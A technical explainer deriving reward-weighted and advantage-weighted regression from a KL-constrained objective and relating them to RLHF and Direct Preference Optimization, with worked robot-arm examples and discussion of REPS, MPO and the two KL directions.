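# Reward-Weighted and Advantage-Weighted Regression, and Their Distance from Direct Preference Optimization

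## Policies, advantages and preference data

Reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression are methods of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Both train a new decision rule to imitate a record of past actions, giving more weight to actions with better results. The weight on each action is an exponential of its reward, or of its advantage over the average action in the same situation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for fine-tuning language models directly on human judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one". Although the data for direct preference optimization (DPO) contain no numerical rewards, its derivation starts from the same equation as that of the weighted methods.

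### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup from a table to a shelf. The positions of the cup and the arm's joints make up the state, s. In this state the arm can take one of three actions, a: grip the handle, grip the rim, or push the cup along the table. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A human operator has previously driven the arm, and in this state the operator gripped the handle 20% of the time, gripped the rim 50% and pushed the cup 30%. Those frequencies are the data policy, μ.

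After each step the arm receives a reward, here 10 points when the cup reaches the shelf and nothing otherwise. The return of an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. (The example uses γ = 1 to keep the numbers round.) Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the remaining quantities in the standard way. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy chooses every action. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the arm first takes action a and the policy chooses from then on. The advantage is the difference between them:

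A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

In this example, a grip on the handle always gets the cup to the shelf, a grip on the rim slips four times in ten, and a push never works. The operator's policy then has the following numbers:

| Motion | Share of the data, μ | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip the handle | 0.2 | 10 | +5 |
| Grip the rim | 0.5 | 6 | +1 |
| Push | 0.3 | 0 | −5 |

The value of the state is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 5. Murphy shows that advantages always average to zero under the policy that defines them, and here 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = 0. The advantage therefore measures only how an action compares with the policy's average, regardless of how favourable the state was.

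The same vocabulary applies to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Many methods also treat each prompt as a separate problem that ends with the response, so there are no later rewards to add up and Q(s,a) is the reward of the response.

### Imitating every recorded action equally

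The plainest way to get a policy out of the operator's record is maximum likelihood: pick the policy under which the recorded actions would have been most probable. In practice this means adjusting the parameters of a neural network to maximise

Σᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

over all recorded pairs of state and action. Applied to recorded behaviour, the procedure goes by the name of behaviour cloning. With three motions and plenty of data, the solution is just the operator's frequencies, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The clone therefore earns 5 points on average, exactly what the operator earned, and it pushes the cup uselessly 30% of the time, because nothing in the sum distinguishes a push from a grip.

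Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on human-written answers is the same computation. It works when the answers are good, but good answers are expensive, and Liu and colleagues add that qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct response. Weighted regression multiplies each term of the sum above by a weight. In the advantage-weighted version, the weight is exp(A/β), where the temperature β sets how sharply the weights favour the best actions.

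### Actions the data does not contain

A more ambitious learner would estimate Q from the record and then choose whichever action has the highest estimate. Such an estimate of Q or V is a critic. The classic algorithm, Q-learning, repeatedly moves Q(s,a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. Murphy notes that with a table of values Q-learning converges to the best possible policy from any source of data, provided that every action in every state comes up infinitely often. A fixed dataset breaks that condition, and offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from such a dataset with no further trials, runs into trouble at exactly this point.

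Suppose the arm could also flick the cup towards the shelf, which the operator never did. A neural network trained as a critic still outputs a value for flicking, extrapolated from the other motions. Say that value is 14, which is higher than the return any motion can achieve. The maximum then selects flicking, and the 14 enters the target for every earlier state that leads to this one, so the error spreads backwards through the record. This can happen even if the critic's errors average zero, because taking a maximum favours overestimates.

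An arm that was still collecting data would flick the cup, fail, and so produce the evidence that corrects the critic. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) identifies the loss of this self-correction as what makes the offline case so much worse, and the problem grows as the dataset shrinks. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the underlying mistake extrapolation error and measured its effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They tested DDPG, an existing algorithm that trains a policy network to output the action that the critic scores highest. They ran it offline on three kinds of data:

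- a million steps collected with a lot of random noise in the actions, for variety;
- a million steps from an already trained expert;
- the live stream of data from a second DDPG agent as that agent learned.

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data in all three cases. When trained on the expert's data, it soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. The live stream is the most informative case because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data, and the only difference was that one of them controlled the robot. Even so, their performance differed widely in every trial.

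*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) attributes the problem to out-of-distribution actions and points out that training never directly reduces the critic's error on them. Critics often rate such actions highest. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compares recorded actions with the actions a learned critic rates highest, across several datasets from the D4RL benchmark. The recorded actions had an average size of around 0.6 to 0.8, while the top-rated ones were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, where there was no data to correct the critic's estimates.

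The common remedy is to keep the new policy close to the data. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a second network to generate actions similar to the recorded ones, then used the critic to select among them. If the constraint is too tight, however, the policy cannot improve much on the operator's habits. Weighted regression also keeps the policy close to the data by training it only on recorded actions, so a high score for flicking never trains the policy to flick.

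### KL divergence and its two directions

"Close to the data" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over actions it is

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

with the sum over all actions. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q changes the answer, sometimes drastically.

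If a policy π always grips the handle, D_KL(π ‖ μ) is log(1/0.2), about 1.61, but D_KL(μ ‖ π) is infinite because the operator sometimes gripped the rim and this policy never does. If π instead flicks the cup half the time and otherwise behaves like the operator, D_KL(μ ‖ π) is only log 2, about 0.69, but D_KL(π ‖ μ) is infinite because the operator never flicked the cup. Keeping D_KL(π ‖ μ) finite therefore rules out actions that are absent from the data, while keeping D_KL(μ ‖ π) finite rules out dropping actions that are present.

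Much of the literature calls D_KL(μ ‖ π) the forward direction and D_KL(π ‖ μ) the reverse direction. Forward KL is "mode-covering" because it pushes the policy to put some probability everywhere the data has some. Reverse KL is "mode-seeking" because it lets the policy settle on one good option. The dropped actions add nothing to the sum, but concentrating on the handle still gave a reverse KL of 1.61 in the example, so *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, slightly overstates the point when it describes this collapse as free of penalty. The better choice of direction depends on the task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better as a penalty when training a small language model on mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the model's outputs more random than was useful.

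Weighted regression involves both directions of KL divergence. Behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood maximises the average of log π(a|s) over the data. This average equals −D_KL(μ ‖ π) minus a term that does not depend on π, so behaviour cloning minimises the forward KL from the data policy μ. The exponential weights come from a constraint that limits the reverse KL, D_KL(π ‖ μ).

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

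Everything so far has assumed that somebody can write down a reward. That is easy when the task is to put a cup on a shelf, but not when it is to give a helpful answer or move gracefully. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) instead showed people two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting one to two seconds, and asked which was better. A judgement took three to five seconds on average, and the experiments with human feedback needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

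Such a comparison, with its label, is a preference pair. It carries less information than a score, but people supply it more reliably. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are still noisy. When the researchers themselves chose the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

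To get from noisy comparisons back to numbers, most of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score r, and that the probability of one item winning depends only on the difference in scores:

P(a₁ preferred to a₂ | s) = σ(r(s,a₁) − r(s,a₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The model can also be used in reverse, to infer the size of a gap from how often judges disagree. If they split 73 to 27 on a pair, the two scores end up one point apart.

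Adding 100 to both scores does not change the formula's result. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can only identify differences in reward. The added amount can vary between prompts, as long as it is the same for both responses to a given prompt. Similarly, V(s) cancels when we subtract the advantage of one action from that of another in the same state.

The model implies that judges almost never err when the gap is wide, but real judges sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

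### The two-stage recipe

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually puts these pieces together in two stages, after some initial supervised fine-tuning. The first stage fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a scalar score. Writing a_w for the preferred response and a_l for the other, training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(s,a_w) − r(s,a_l))

over the labelled pairs. This is maximum likelihood again, applied to the judges' choices instead of the operator's actions. The second stage discards the labels and trains the policy by reinforcement learning to maximise

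E[r(s,a)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and it plays the part that μ plays for the robot arm.

Ziegler and colleagues applied this recipe to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their labellers picked the best of four responses, so the first-stage loss had four terms instead of the two above. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. The KL penalty was partly meant to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. A policy that moves far from the responses people judged will produce some that score well by mistake, which is the flicking problem with a reward model in place of the critic. On a summarisation task, a policy whose reward model received fresh labels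 throughout training beat one whose reward model saw only the original model's outputs 71% of the time.

The recipe works, but Rafailov and colleagues note that it is computationally demanding because it requires training several models and constantly sampling from the policy during training. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out that proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for the second stage, also needs its own critic.

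The second-stage objective has an exact solution, a reweighted copy of the reference policy, which was already established by 2023. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calls it well known and cites work from 2010 onwards, and Rafailov and colleagues also credit earlier papers for it. Weighted regression turns this solution into a loss on recorded actions, each with a number attached. DPO turns the same solution into a loss on preference pairs and needs no separate reward model.

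## The exponentiated target and the likelihood that fits it

All the weighted-regression methods rest on one two-step derivation. The first step finds the best policy within a fixed KL divergence of the data policy μ, which is μ multiplied by exp(A/β) and rescaled. The second trains a neural network to match that policy, using a behaviour cloning loss with a weight on each recorded action. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives both steps in full. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Badrinath and colleagues, 2026) follows the same derivation to train a policy that picks practice puzzles for chess learners.

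### The best policy near the data

The aim is to find a policy π with a higher expected return than μ. Peng and colleagues start from the identity that the gap in expected return between π and μ equals the expected discounted sum, along π's trajectories, of advantages measured under μ. This holds because each advantage is the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s). In the discounted sum, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the return minus the value of the starting state.

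The path depends on π, but the data contain only the states that μ visited, so Peng and colleagues average over the recorded states instead. This is a good approximation only while π behaves much like μ, so the limit on the KL divergence also keeps the objective accurate.

For a single state, with s left out of the notation, the problem is to maximise

Σ π(a) A(a), subject to D_KL(π ‖ μ) ≤ ε and Σ π(a) = 1

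where ε is the permitted divergence. (With many states the limit applies to the average divergence, so one β serves them all.) The standard tool is a Lagrangian, which moves each constraint into the objective with a multiplier in front of it:

L = Σ π(a) A(a) + β(ε − Σ π(a) log [π(a)/μ(a)]) + α(1 − Σ π(a))

Differentiating with respect to the probability of one action gives

∂L/∂π(a) = A(a) − β log π(a) + β log μ(a) − β − α

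and setting this to zero gives

log π(a) = log μ(a) + A(a)/β − 1 − α/β

The last two terms are the same for every action, so they only rescale the result, and α takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. Exponentiating both sides and restoring s produces the exponentiated target:

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ μ(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β)

This stationary point is a maximum because the expected advantage is linear in π and the KL divergence is convex. Replacing A with Q gives the same π*, since the extra factor exp(V(s)/β) cancels between the numerator and Z(s).

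The derivative in the appendix of *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) has the signs of the KL terms reversed. Taken literally, it would lead to exp(−A/β), which favours the worst actions. The paper's final formula is correct.

### β as the price of leaving the data

The multiplier β is the rate at which the best achievable expected advantage rises as the limit ε on KL divergence loosens. Each further step away from the data gains less advantage per unit of divergence. A high β penalizes departures from μ heavily and so keeps π* near μ.

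Take a state with three actions, where μ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q = (1, 2, 4). The value is V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9, so the advantages are (−0.9, 0.1, 2.1). At β = 1 the exponentials are about 0.407, 1.105 and 8.166. Multiplying them by μ gives 0.203, 0.332 and 1.633, which add up to Z ≈ 2.168, and dividing by Z gives the target. The same computation at other temperatures gives:

| β | π* | Expected Q | D_KL(π* ‖ μ) |
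|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) | 1.90 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.406, 0.298, 0.296) | 2.19 | 0.03 |
| 1 | (0.094, 0.153, 0.753) | 3.41 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | (0.006, 0.027, 0.967) | 3.93 | 1.43 |
| Near 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 4.00 | 1.61 |

Each ε up to 1.61 corresponds to one β, so a user can set either. Expected Q rises more slowly as divergence grows. Lowering β from 5 to 1 increases expected Q by 1.22 and divergence by 0.71, while lowering it from 1 to 0.5 increases divergence by roughly the same amount but expected Q by only 0.52.

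The middle action is better than average, yet it loses probability when β is 5 or lower. Taking logarithms of the target shows why:

β log [π*(a|s)/μ(a|s)] = A(s,a) − β log Z(s)

An action gains probability only if its advantage exceeds β log Z(s). The best action increases Z(s), which raises this threshold for the others. The threshold is about 0.77 at β = 1 and 0.14 at β = 5, and the middle action's advantage of 0.1 is below both. The threshold drops below 0.1 only once β reaches about 7, and above that the middle action gains very little, with a probability of 0.301 at β = 10. Log Z is never negative, because the advantages average zero under μ and the exponential is convex.

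μ is also a factor in the target, so untried actions such as the robot arm's flick keep probability zero. *SAGE* (2026) studies a drawback of this restriction in language models trained on problems where an answer is either right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). Every correct answer gets the same multiplier, exp(1/β), relative to the wrong ones. If the reference policy reaches the right answer by one route 10% of the time and by another 0.1% of the time, the target preserves that 100-to-1 ratio. According to *SAGE*, probability then concentrates in regions the reference policy already favoured, which overshadows rarer lines of reasoning.

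### From the target to a weighted likelihood

The formula for π* is exact but can't be used directly. Evaluating it requires the probabilities μ(a|s), while an offline dataset usually contains only actions drawn from μ. The formula also defines π* separately for each state, so it gives no rule for new states. We therefore look for the network π_θ, with parameters θ, that is closest to π*. The literature calls this a projection, and here it minimises D_KL(π* ‖ π_θ), with the target first.

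By the definition of KL divergence,

D_KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = Σ π*(a|s) log π*(a|s) − Σ π*(a|s) log π_θ(a|s)

The parameters θ do not appear in the first sum, so training can ignore it. The remaining task is to maximise

Σ π*(a|s) log π_θ(a|s)

Substituting the formula for π* turns this into

Σ μ(a|s) [exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s)] log π_θ(a|s)

A sum weighted by μ(a|s) is an average over actions drawn from μ, and the recorded actions are exactly such draws. Averaging over the N recorded pairs of state and action therefore approximates it:

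(1/N) Σᵢ [exp(A(sᵢ,aᵢ)/β) / Z(sᵢ)] log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

Peng and colleagues then drop Z(s), which changes how much each state counts relative to the others but not the comparison between actions within a state. What remains is the weighted-regression objective:

maximise Σᵢ exp(A(sᵢ,aᵢ)/β) log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

To check this on the example, suppose the data hold 1,000 visits to the three-action state, with the actions taken 500, 300 and 200 times. Multiplying by the weights changes these counts to about 203, 332 and 1,633. Maximum likelihood sets each action's probability to its share of the weighted total, which gives 0.094, 0.153 and 0.753, the same as π* at β = 1. The fit doesn't require computing Z, because the network's probabilities already sum to one.

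Fitting the policy doesn't require knowing μ either. Correcting for data drawn from μ instead of π* would normally require the ratio π*(a|s)/μ(a|s), but μ is a factor of π*, so it cancels and leaves exp(A/β)/Z(s). The policy update draws no actions from the new policy, so it never needs a critic's score for an action outside the data, though training the critic may still require such scores, depending on the method. In the chess system, for example, Chess.com served puzzles at random from a band around the player's rating, typically within 200 points, but the policy loss of Nie and colleagues contains no term for that rule.

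Computing the loss requires the new policy's probability for each recorded action. This is easy with three actions, but the chess data has 441,113 puzzles, and calculating one probability exactly means summing over all of them. Nie and colleagues approximated the sum using only the puzzles in the current training batch.

### No recorded action gets a negative weight

The exponential weight is always positive, so each record pushes up the probability of its action, even for the worst action, which has a weight of 0.407 at β = 1 in the example. That action's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.094 only because the probabilities must add up to one and each record of the best action has twenty times the weight.

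That competition requires better actions in the same state, or in states that the network treats as similar. If a state occurs only once in the data, with an action whose advantage is −0.9, the loss there is −0.407 log π_θ(a|s), which is smallest when the network gives the bad action probability 1. The low weight reduces the record's influence, but training on it still pushes the action's probability up. In a continuous state space nearly every state occurs only once, so the method depends heavily on how the network generalises.

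Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise its expected return, typically multiply the gradient of log π_θ(a|s) by the advantage, so a negative advantage lowers the probability of the action. Repeating this on a fixed set of records is risky because log π has no lower bound, and the loss can keep improving as the probability approaches zero. Positive weights prevent this, but training then distinguishes a bad action from a good one only by giving it a smaller weight.

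### Projecting in the other direction

The network could also match the target by minimising the divergence with the policy first:

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π*) = E[log π_θ(a|s) − log μ(a|s) − A(s,a)/β] + log Z(s)

where the average E runs over actions drawn from π_θ. This expression needs two things that weighted regression avoids. Someone has to sample actions from the new policy and estimate their advantages, including for actions the data never contained. It also requires the probability μ(a|s) of each sampled action, which usually means training another network to imitate the data. Nair and colleagues found that such imitation models fitted the data less and less well once a simulated robot began adding new experience, and they suggest this as a reason why methods that relied on them improved slowly.

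The names for the two directions are confusing, so it is safer to rely on the formulas. The main text of *AWAC* calls D_KL(π* ‖ π_θ) the forward direction, but its appendix calls the same formula the reverse. The appendix also proves that if the policy gives every action a probability of at least c, then D_KL(π* ‖ π_θ) is at most D_KL(π_θ ‖ π*)/c. This bound provides a guarantee when minimising D_KL(π_θ ‖ π*), which AWAC does not do.

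Multiplying the expression for D_KL(π_θ ‖ π*) by β and rearranging gives

E[A(s,a)] − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ μ) = β log Z(s) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π*)

The left side is the original objective, with β as a fixed penalty weight, and log Z(s) does not depend on the policy. Minimising D_KL(π_θ ‖ π*) therefore maximises that objective over the policies the network can represent. Weighted regression solves a different problem, which has the same answer only if the network can match π* exactly.

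Chan and Silva (2021), in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, examined the possible drawbacks of this substitution for a target proportional to the exponential of the action values, without the factor μ. They proved stronger guarantees of improvement for the divergence with the policy first, and showed that reducing the divergence with the target first can make a policy worse. In simple environments with continuous actions, putting the target first could lead to more exploration but a less optimal policy.

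Online reinforcement learning usually has the opposite constraint. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) studies language models that search for short routes through 20 cities, a problem with about 10¹⁸ possible tours. Sampling from the model is easy but sampling from the target is infeasible, so standard online training puts the policy first. Weighted regression can put the target first because reweighting the recorded actions approximates sampling from the target. The approximation is good only if μ took the good actions often enough. At β = 0.5 in the three-action example, a fifth of the records carry 97% of the weight.

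### Covering all good actions or settling on one

When the policy has a free probability for each of three actions, both projections reach π*, so the choice between them does not affect the result. *TMPO* uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if the divergence with the target first is at most δ, no option's probability is off by more than √(δ/2). The inequality also holds with the two distributions swapped, so it does not support *TMPO*'s claim that only the target-first direction guarantees diversity. The directions behave differently when the network cannot closely match the target.

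Suppose the cup has two handles, at positions −1 and +1, and the gripper slips anywhere in between. The target puts half its probability near each handle. The policy is a bell curve over positions, a common choice for robots, so it has only one peak. Minimising D_KL(π* ‖ π_θ) matches the mean and variance of the target, which centres the curve on 0, where the gripper slips. Minimising D_KL(π_θ ‖ π*) instead puts the curve over one of the handles, because this divergence heavily penalises probability in the gap but only slightly penalises ignoring the other handle.

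*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, calculates D_KL(π_θ ‖ π*) exactly for a target made of separate clusters. If the policy can copy only one cluster, with a share w of the target's probability, the divergence is −log w. For clusters with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the divergences are 0.51 and 0.92, so the policy copies the larger cluster.

The larger cluster isn't necessarily the better one, because its share depends on μ as well as on the advantage. If the operator used one handle 90% of the time with an advantage of −0.1 and the other 10% of the time with an advantage of 0.9, the worse handle has the larger share of π* at β = 1, but the better handle has the larger share at β = 0.3.

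Neumann (2011), in *Variational Inference for Policy Search in changing Situations*, compared the two projections on robot control and argued for putting the policy first. He called policies fitted with the target first "reward-attracted", because they reproduce rewarded experience and neglect bad experience. Reward-weighted regression produces policies of this kind. He called policies fitted the other way "cost-averse". In one test, a simulated cannon had to hit targets up to 10 metres away in varying wind by choosing a launch angle and a speed. Several combinations hit the same target, and the average of two good shots may miss. With bell-curve policies, the cost-averse projection finally missed by an average of 0.08 metres, compared with 0.26 for the reward-attracted one.

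The gap was smaller when a simulated two-link robot had to keep its balance after pushes of varying force, with final scores of −51.2 and −62.1. Neumann acknowledged that the cost-averse policy could settle on an inferior solution, although he did not observe this. The policy was also slow to compute, with one balancing trial taking 90 minutes in a simplified version and 10 hours in the full one. His results are strong evidence against averaging over several solutions with a single bell curve, but they are less informative about policies that can represent several peaks.

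### Relative entropy policy search

The constrained derivation predates the deep-learning methods. Peters, Mülling and Altün developed it for robot learning in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (2010), and Peters wrote a technical report with the same title in 2007. They were concerned that a policy that jumps to the best action seen so far discards most of its experience and stops improving too early. Their method, REPS, therefore limits how far each update can move from the observed data.

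REPS applies its limit to the joint distribution of states and actions, so the new policy must also visit states in roughly the same proportions as the data. A further constraint requires those proportions to be consistent with how actions lead from one state to the next. The multipliers for this constraint turn out to be a value function V, and the weight on an action becomes exp(δ/β), where

δ(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

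and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. This δ, the Bellman error, has the form of an advantage, but V does not come from fitting observed returns. REPS finds V and β together by minimising a single convex function, the dual of the constrained problem.

For one state with known advantages, the dual is

g(β) = βε + β log Σ μ(a) exp(A(a)/β)

Its slope is ε − D_KL(π* ‖ μ), so the minimum lies at the temperature where the target's divergence from μ equals ε. The user chooses ε, which limits how far the policy may move, and the method computes the temperature β. In the three-action example, setting ε = 0.74 gives β ≈ 1.

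Peters and colleagues computed the new policy directly from the formula, without projecting it onto a neural network. REPS learned faster than the established algorithm SARSA on a standard task of driving an underpowered car up a hill. In simulated table tennis, it trained the component that chose among a large set of strokes. Starting from a policy that hit the ball 24% of the time, it could stall at around 39%, but with a better starting policy it reached up to 59%. Such sensitivity is expected, because the update can only reweight the actions in its data. Reward-weighted regression makes very similar updates but is derived differently, from expectation-maximization, and Peters and colleagues wrote that the relation between the two was "not yet fully understood".

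### Maximum a posteriori policy optimization

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) combined the exponential target with neural networks and a learned critic. The algorithm, MPO, uses its current policy in place of μ. For each state in its stored experience, it draws several new actions from that policy, scores them with the critic and gives each a weight proportional to exp(Q/β). MPO normalises the weights for each state to sum to one, which means it estimates the normalising constant instead of dropping it.

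Like REPS, MPO takes a limit ε and finds β by minimising the dual. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that a good β is hard to guess because rewards and KL divergences have no common scale. Multiplying every reward by ten requires a β ten times as large, while ε can stay the same. They used ε = 0.1 for all their continuous-control tasks. Unlike REPS, MPO keeps the state distribution of the stored data and changes only how it chooses actions in each state. The critic can then evaluate many actions per state without new trials on the robot.

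MPO next fits its network by weighted maximum likelihood, with a separate limit on how far the network may move from the current policy. For bell-curve policies, the limit was 0.1 on the mean but only 0.0001 on the spread, so that the policy would not stop exploring too soon. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that limiting the fitting step greatly increased stability. On a simulated obstacle course for a two-legged walker, MPO needed about 70,000 attempts to match PPO's performance after roughly a million.

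Those results came from a robot that kept collecting experience. Offline, if new actions are drawn from the policy, the critic again has to score actions that aren't in the data. Nair and colleagues adapted MPO to start from recorded data and then continue with live practice, and saw no improvement in most of their environments. They had no public code, so they built their version by modifying AWAC, and the failure may be partly due to their implementation.

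## Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression treats reinforcement learning as a statistical estimation problem. This gives a weighted likelihood of the same form as in REPS and MPO, but without the limit on KL divergence from which those methods get their exponential weights. Peters and Schaal (2007) introduced it in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* as a way for robot arms to learn motor commands.

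### Reward as an improper probability

Reward-weighted regression builds on *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997). The paper studies a learning rule, proposed by Hinton in 1989, that can change a policy's parameters by a large amount in one update instead of following a gradient in small steps. It shows that, under certain conditions, every update still raises the average return. The proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximization (EM), a standard procedure for fitting a statistical model when part of the data is hidden. The E-step uses the current model to estimate the hidden part, and the M-step refits the model to those estimates.

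We can bring rewards into this scheme by supposing that every action either succeeds or fails, with a probability of success proportional to its reward. Maximising the expected reward is then the same as maximising the probability of success, and the hidden variable is the action that produced a success. Rewards must be positive for this to work, but they needn't add up to one, so Peters and Schaal call the result an "improper" probability.

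In the cup example, multiplying the operator's shares (0.2, 0.5 and 0.3) by the average rewards (10, 6 and 0) gives 2 for the handle, 3 for the rim and 0 for the push. The handle therefore accounts for 40% of successes and the rim for 60%. A policy with those probabilities earns 7.6 points on average, up from the operator's 5, and a second round raises the average to 8.1. Because the push has a reward of exactly zero, its probability falls to zero after one round and stays there.

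For the general case, let u(r) be a positive function of the reward. Peters and Schaal approximate the objective by a sum over n recorded actions:

J(θ) = Σᵢ π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ) u(rᵢ)

For any set of positive weights q(i) that add up to one, Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) gives a lower bound:

log J(θ) ≥ Σᵢ q(i) [log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ) + log u(rᵢ) − log q(i)]

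The E-step picks the q that makes the two sides equal at the current θ:

q(i) = π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ) u(rᵢ) / Σⱼ π_θ(aⱼ|sⱼ) u(rⱼ)

*An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which applies the same bound to language models, shows that the gap between the two sides is exactly the KL divergence from q to this choice. The M-step then holds q fixed and maximises

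Σᵢ q(i) log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

since θ appears in no other term. Raising the bound also raises J, because J started out equal to the bound and can't be below it afterwards. With few records, though, sampling noise can still make the real policy worse.

If the records come from the current policy, its more likely actions already appear more often, so multiplying by π_θ would count their probability twice. Peters and Schaal therefore replace the probabilities with relative frequencies, so each record's weight, q(i) = u(rᵢ) / Σⱼ u(rⱼ), is proportional to its transformed reward. When u is an exponential, the result is the weighted-regression objective from the previous section with the reward in place of the advantage.

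### A closed-form update

Peters and Schaal used a bell-curve policy whose mean is a linear function of fixed features of the state, φ(s)ᵀθ, and whose variance σ² sets how much the robot explores. For such a policy, log π_θ(a|s) is minus the squared distance between the action and the mean, divided by 2σ², plus terms that don't involve θ. The M-step therefore reduces to weighted least squares, which has an exact solution:

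θ = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀWY

Here the rows of Φ are the features of the recorded states, the rows of Y are the recorded actions, and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights q(i). The new σ² is the weighted squared error left after the fit, so exploration narrows as the well-rewarded actions lie closer to the fit.

This update has no learning rate to tune. Peters and Schaal considered gradient methods too slow for a robot that learns while it moves, and worried that random search would propose commands unfit to run on a physical machine. Weighted least squares is more conservative. If the only feature is a constant, for example, the new mean is a weighted average of the commands already tried, so it can't lie outside their range.

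### Setting the temperature from the data

The transformation they chose was

u(r) = τ exp(−τr), for r > 0

This function falls as r rises, although Peters and Schaal asked for a transformation that preserves the best solution. The formula makes sense only if r is a positive cost. The longer journal version, *Learning to Control in Operational Space* (Peters and Schaal, 2008), starts explicitly from a cost and uses an exponential to turn it into a reward. For a cost c, the weight is exp(−τc), which equals exp(reward/β) with a reward of −c and a temperature β = 1/τ.

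The factor τ in front cancels when the weights are normalised, but it matters for choosing τ, which the M-step also does. The relevant part of the bound is

Σᵢ q(i) log u(cᵢ) = Σᵢ q(i) (log τ − τcᵢ)

Without log τ, the best choice would be τ = 0, which ignores the costs altogether. With it, setting the derivative to zero gives

τ = Σᵢ u(cᵢ) / Σᵢ u(cᵢ) cᵢ

where the weights on the right use the old τ. In other words, the new β is the weighted average cost.

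Suppose a robot has tried the commands 2, 3 and 5, with costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and τ is still 0.5 from a time when costs were much higher. The normalised weights are nearly equal, at 0.356, 0.338 and 0.306, so the average command drops only from 3.33 to 3.26. The weighted average cost is 0.226, so the rule raises τ to 4.4. This changes the weights to 0.52, 0.34 and 0.14 and lowers the average command to 2.75. As the policy improves and costs shrink, τ keeps rising, so the weights continue to separate good commands from slightly worse ones.

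Peters and Schaal illustrated the benefit of adapting τ on a problem with a one-dimensional state, a one-dimensional action and a linear policy. Learning was four times as fast as with a fixed τ, and the adaptation helped avoid local minima. This is a single toy problem, and the size of the gain presumably depends on how poorly the fixed τ suited it.

Other methods handle the temperature differently. In the earlier paper *Reinforcement Learning by Probability Matching*, Sabes and Jordan fitted the policy to a target proportional to exp(r/T), with the policy as the first argument of the KL divergence. They proposed starting T at about 1 and lowering it gradually as performance improved, so that the learner would explore first and settle later. REPS and MPO compute β, whereas Peng and colleagues used a constant that the user sets by hand, which they found was also effective and made the algorithm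 simpler.

### Robot arms with more joints than they need

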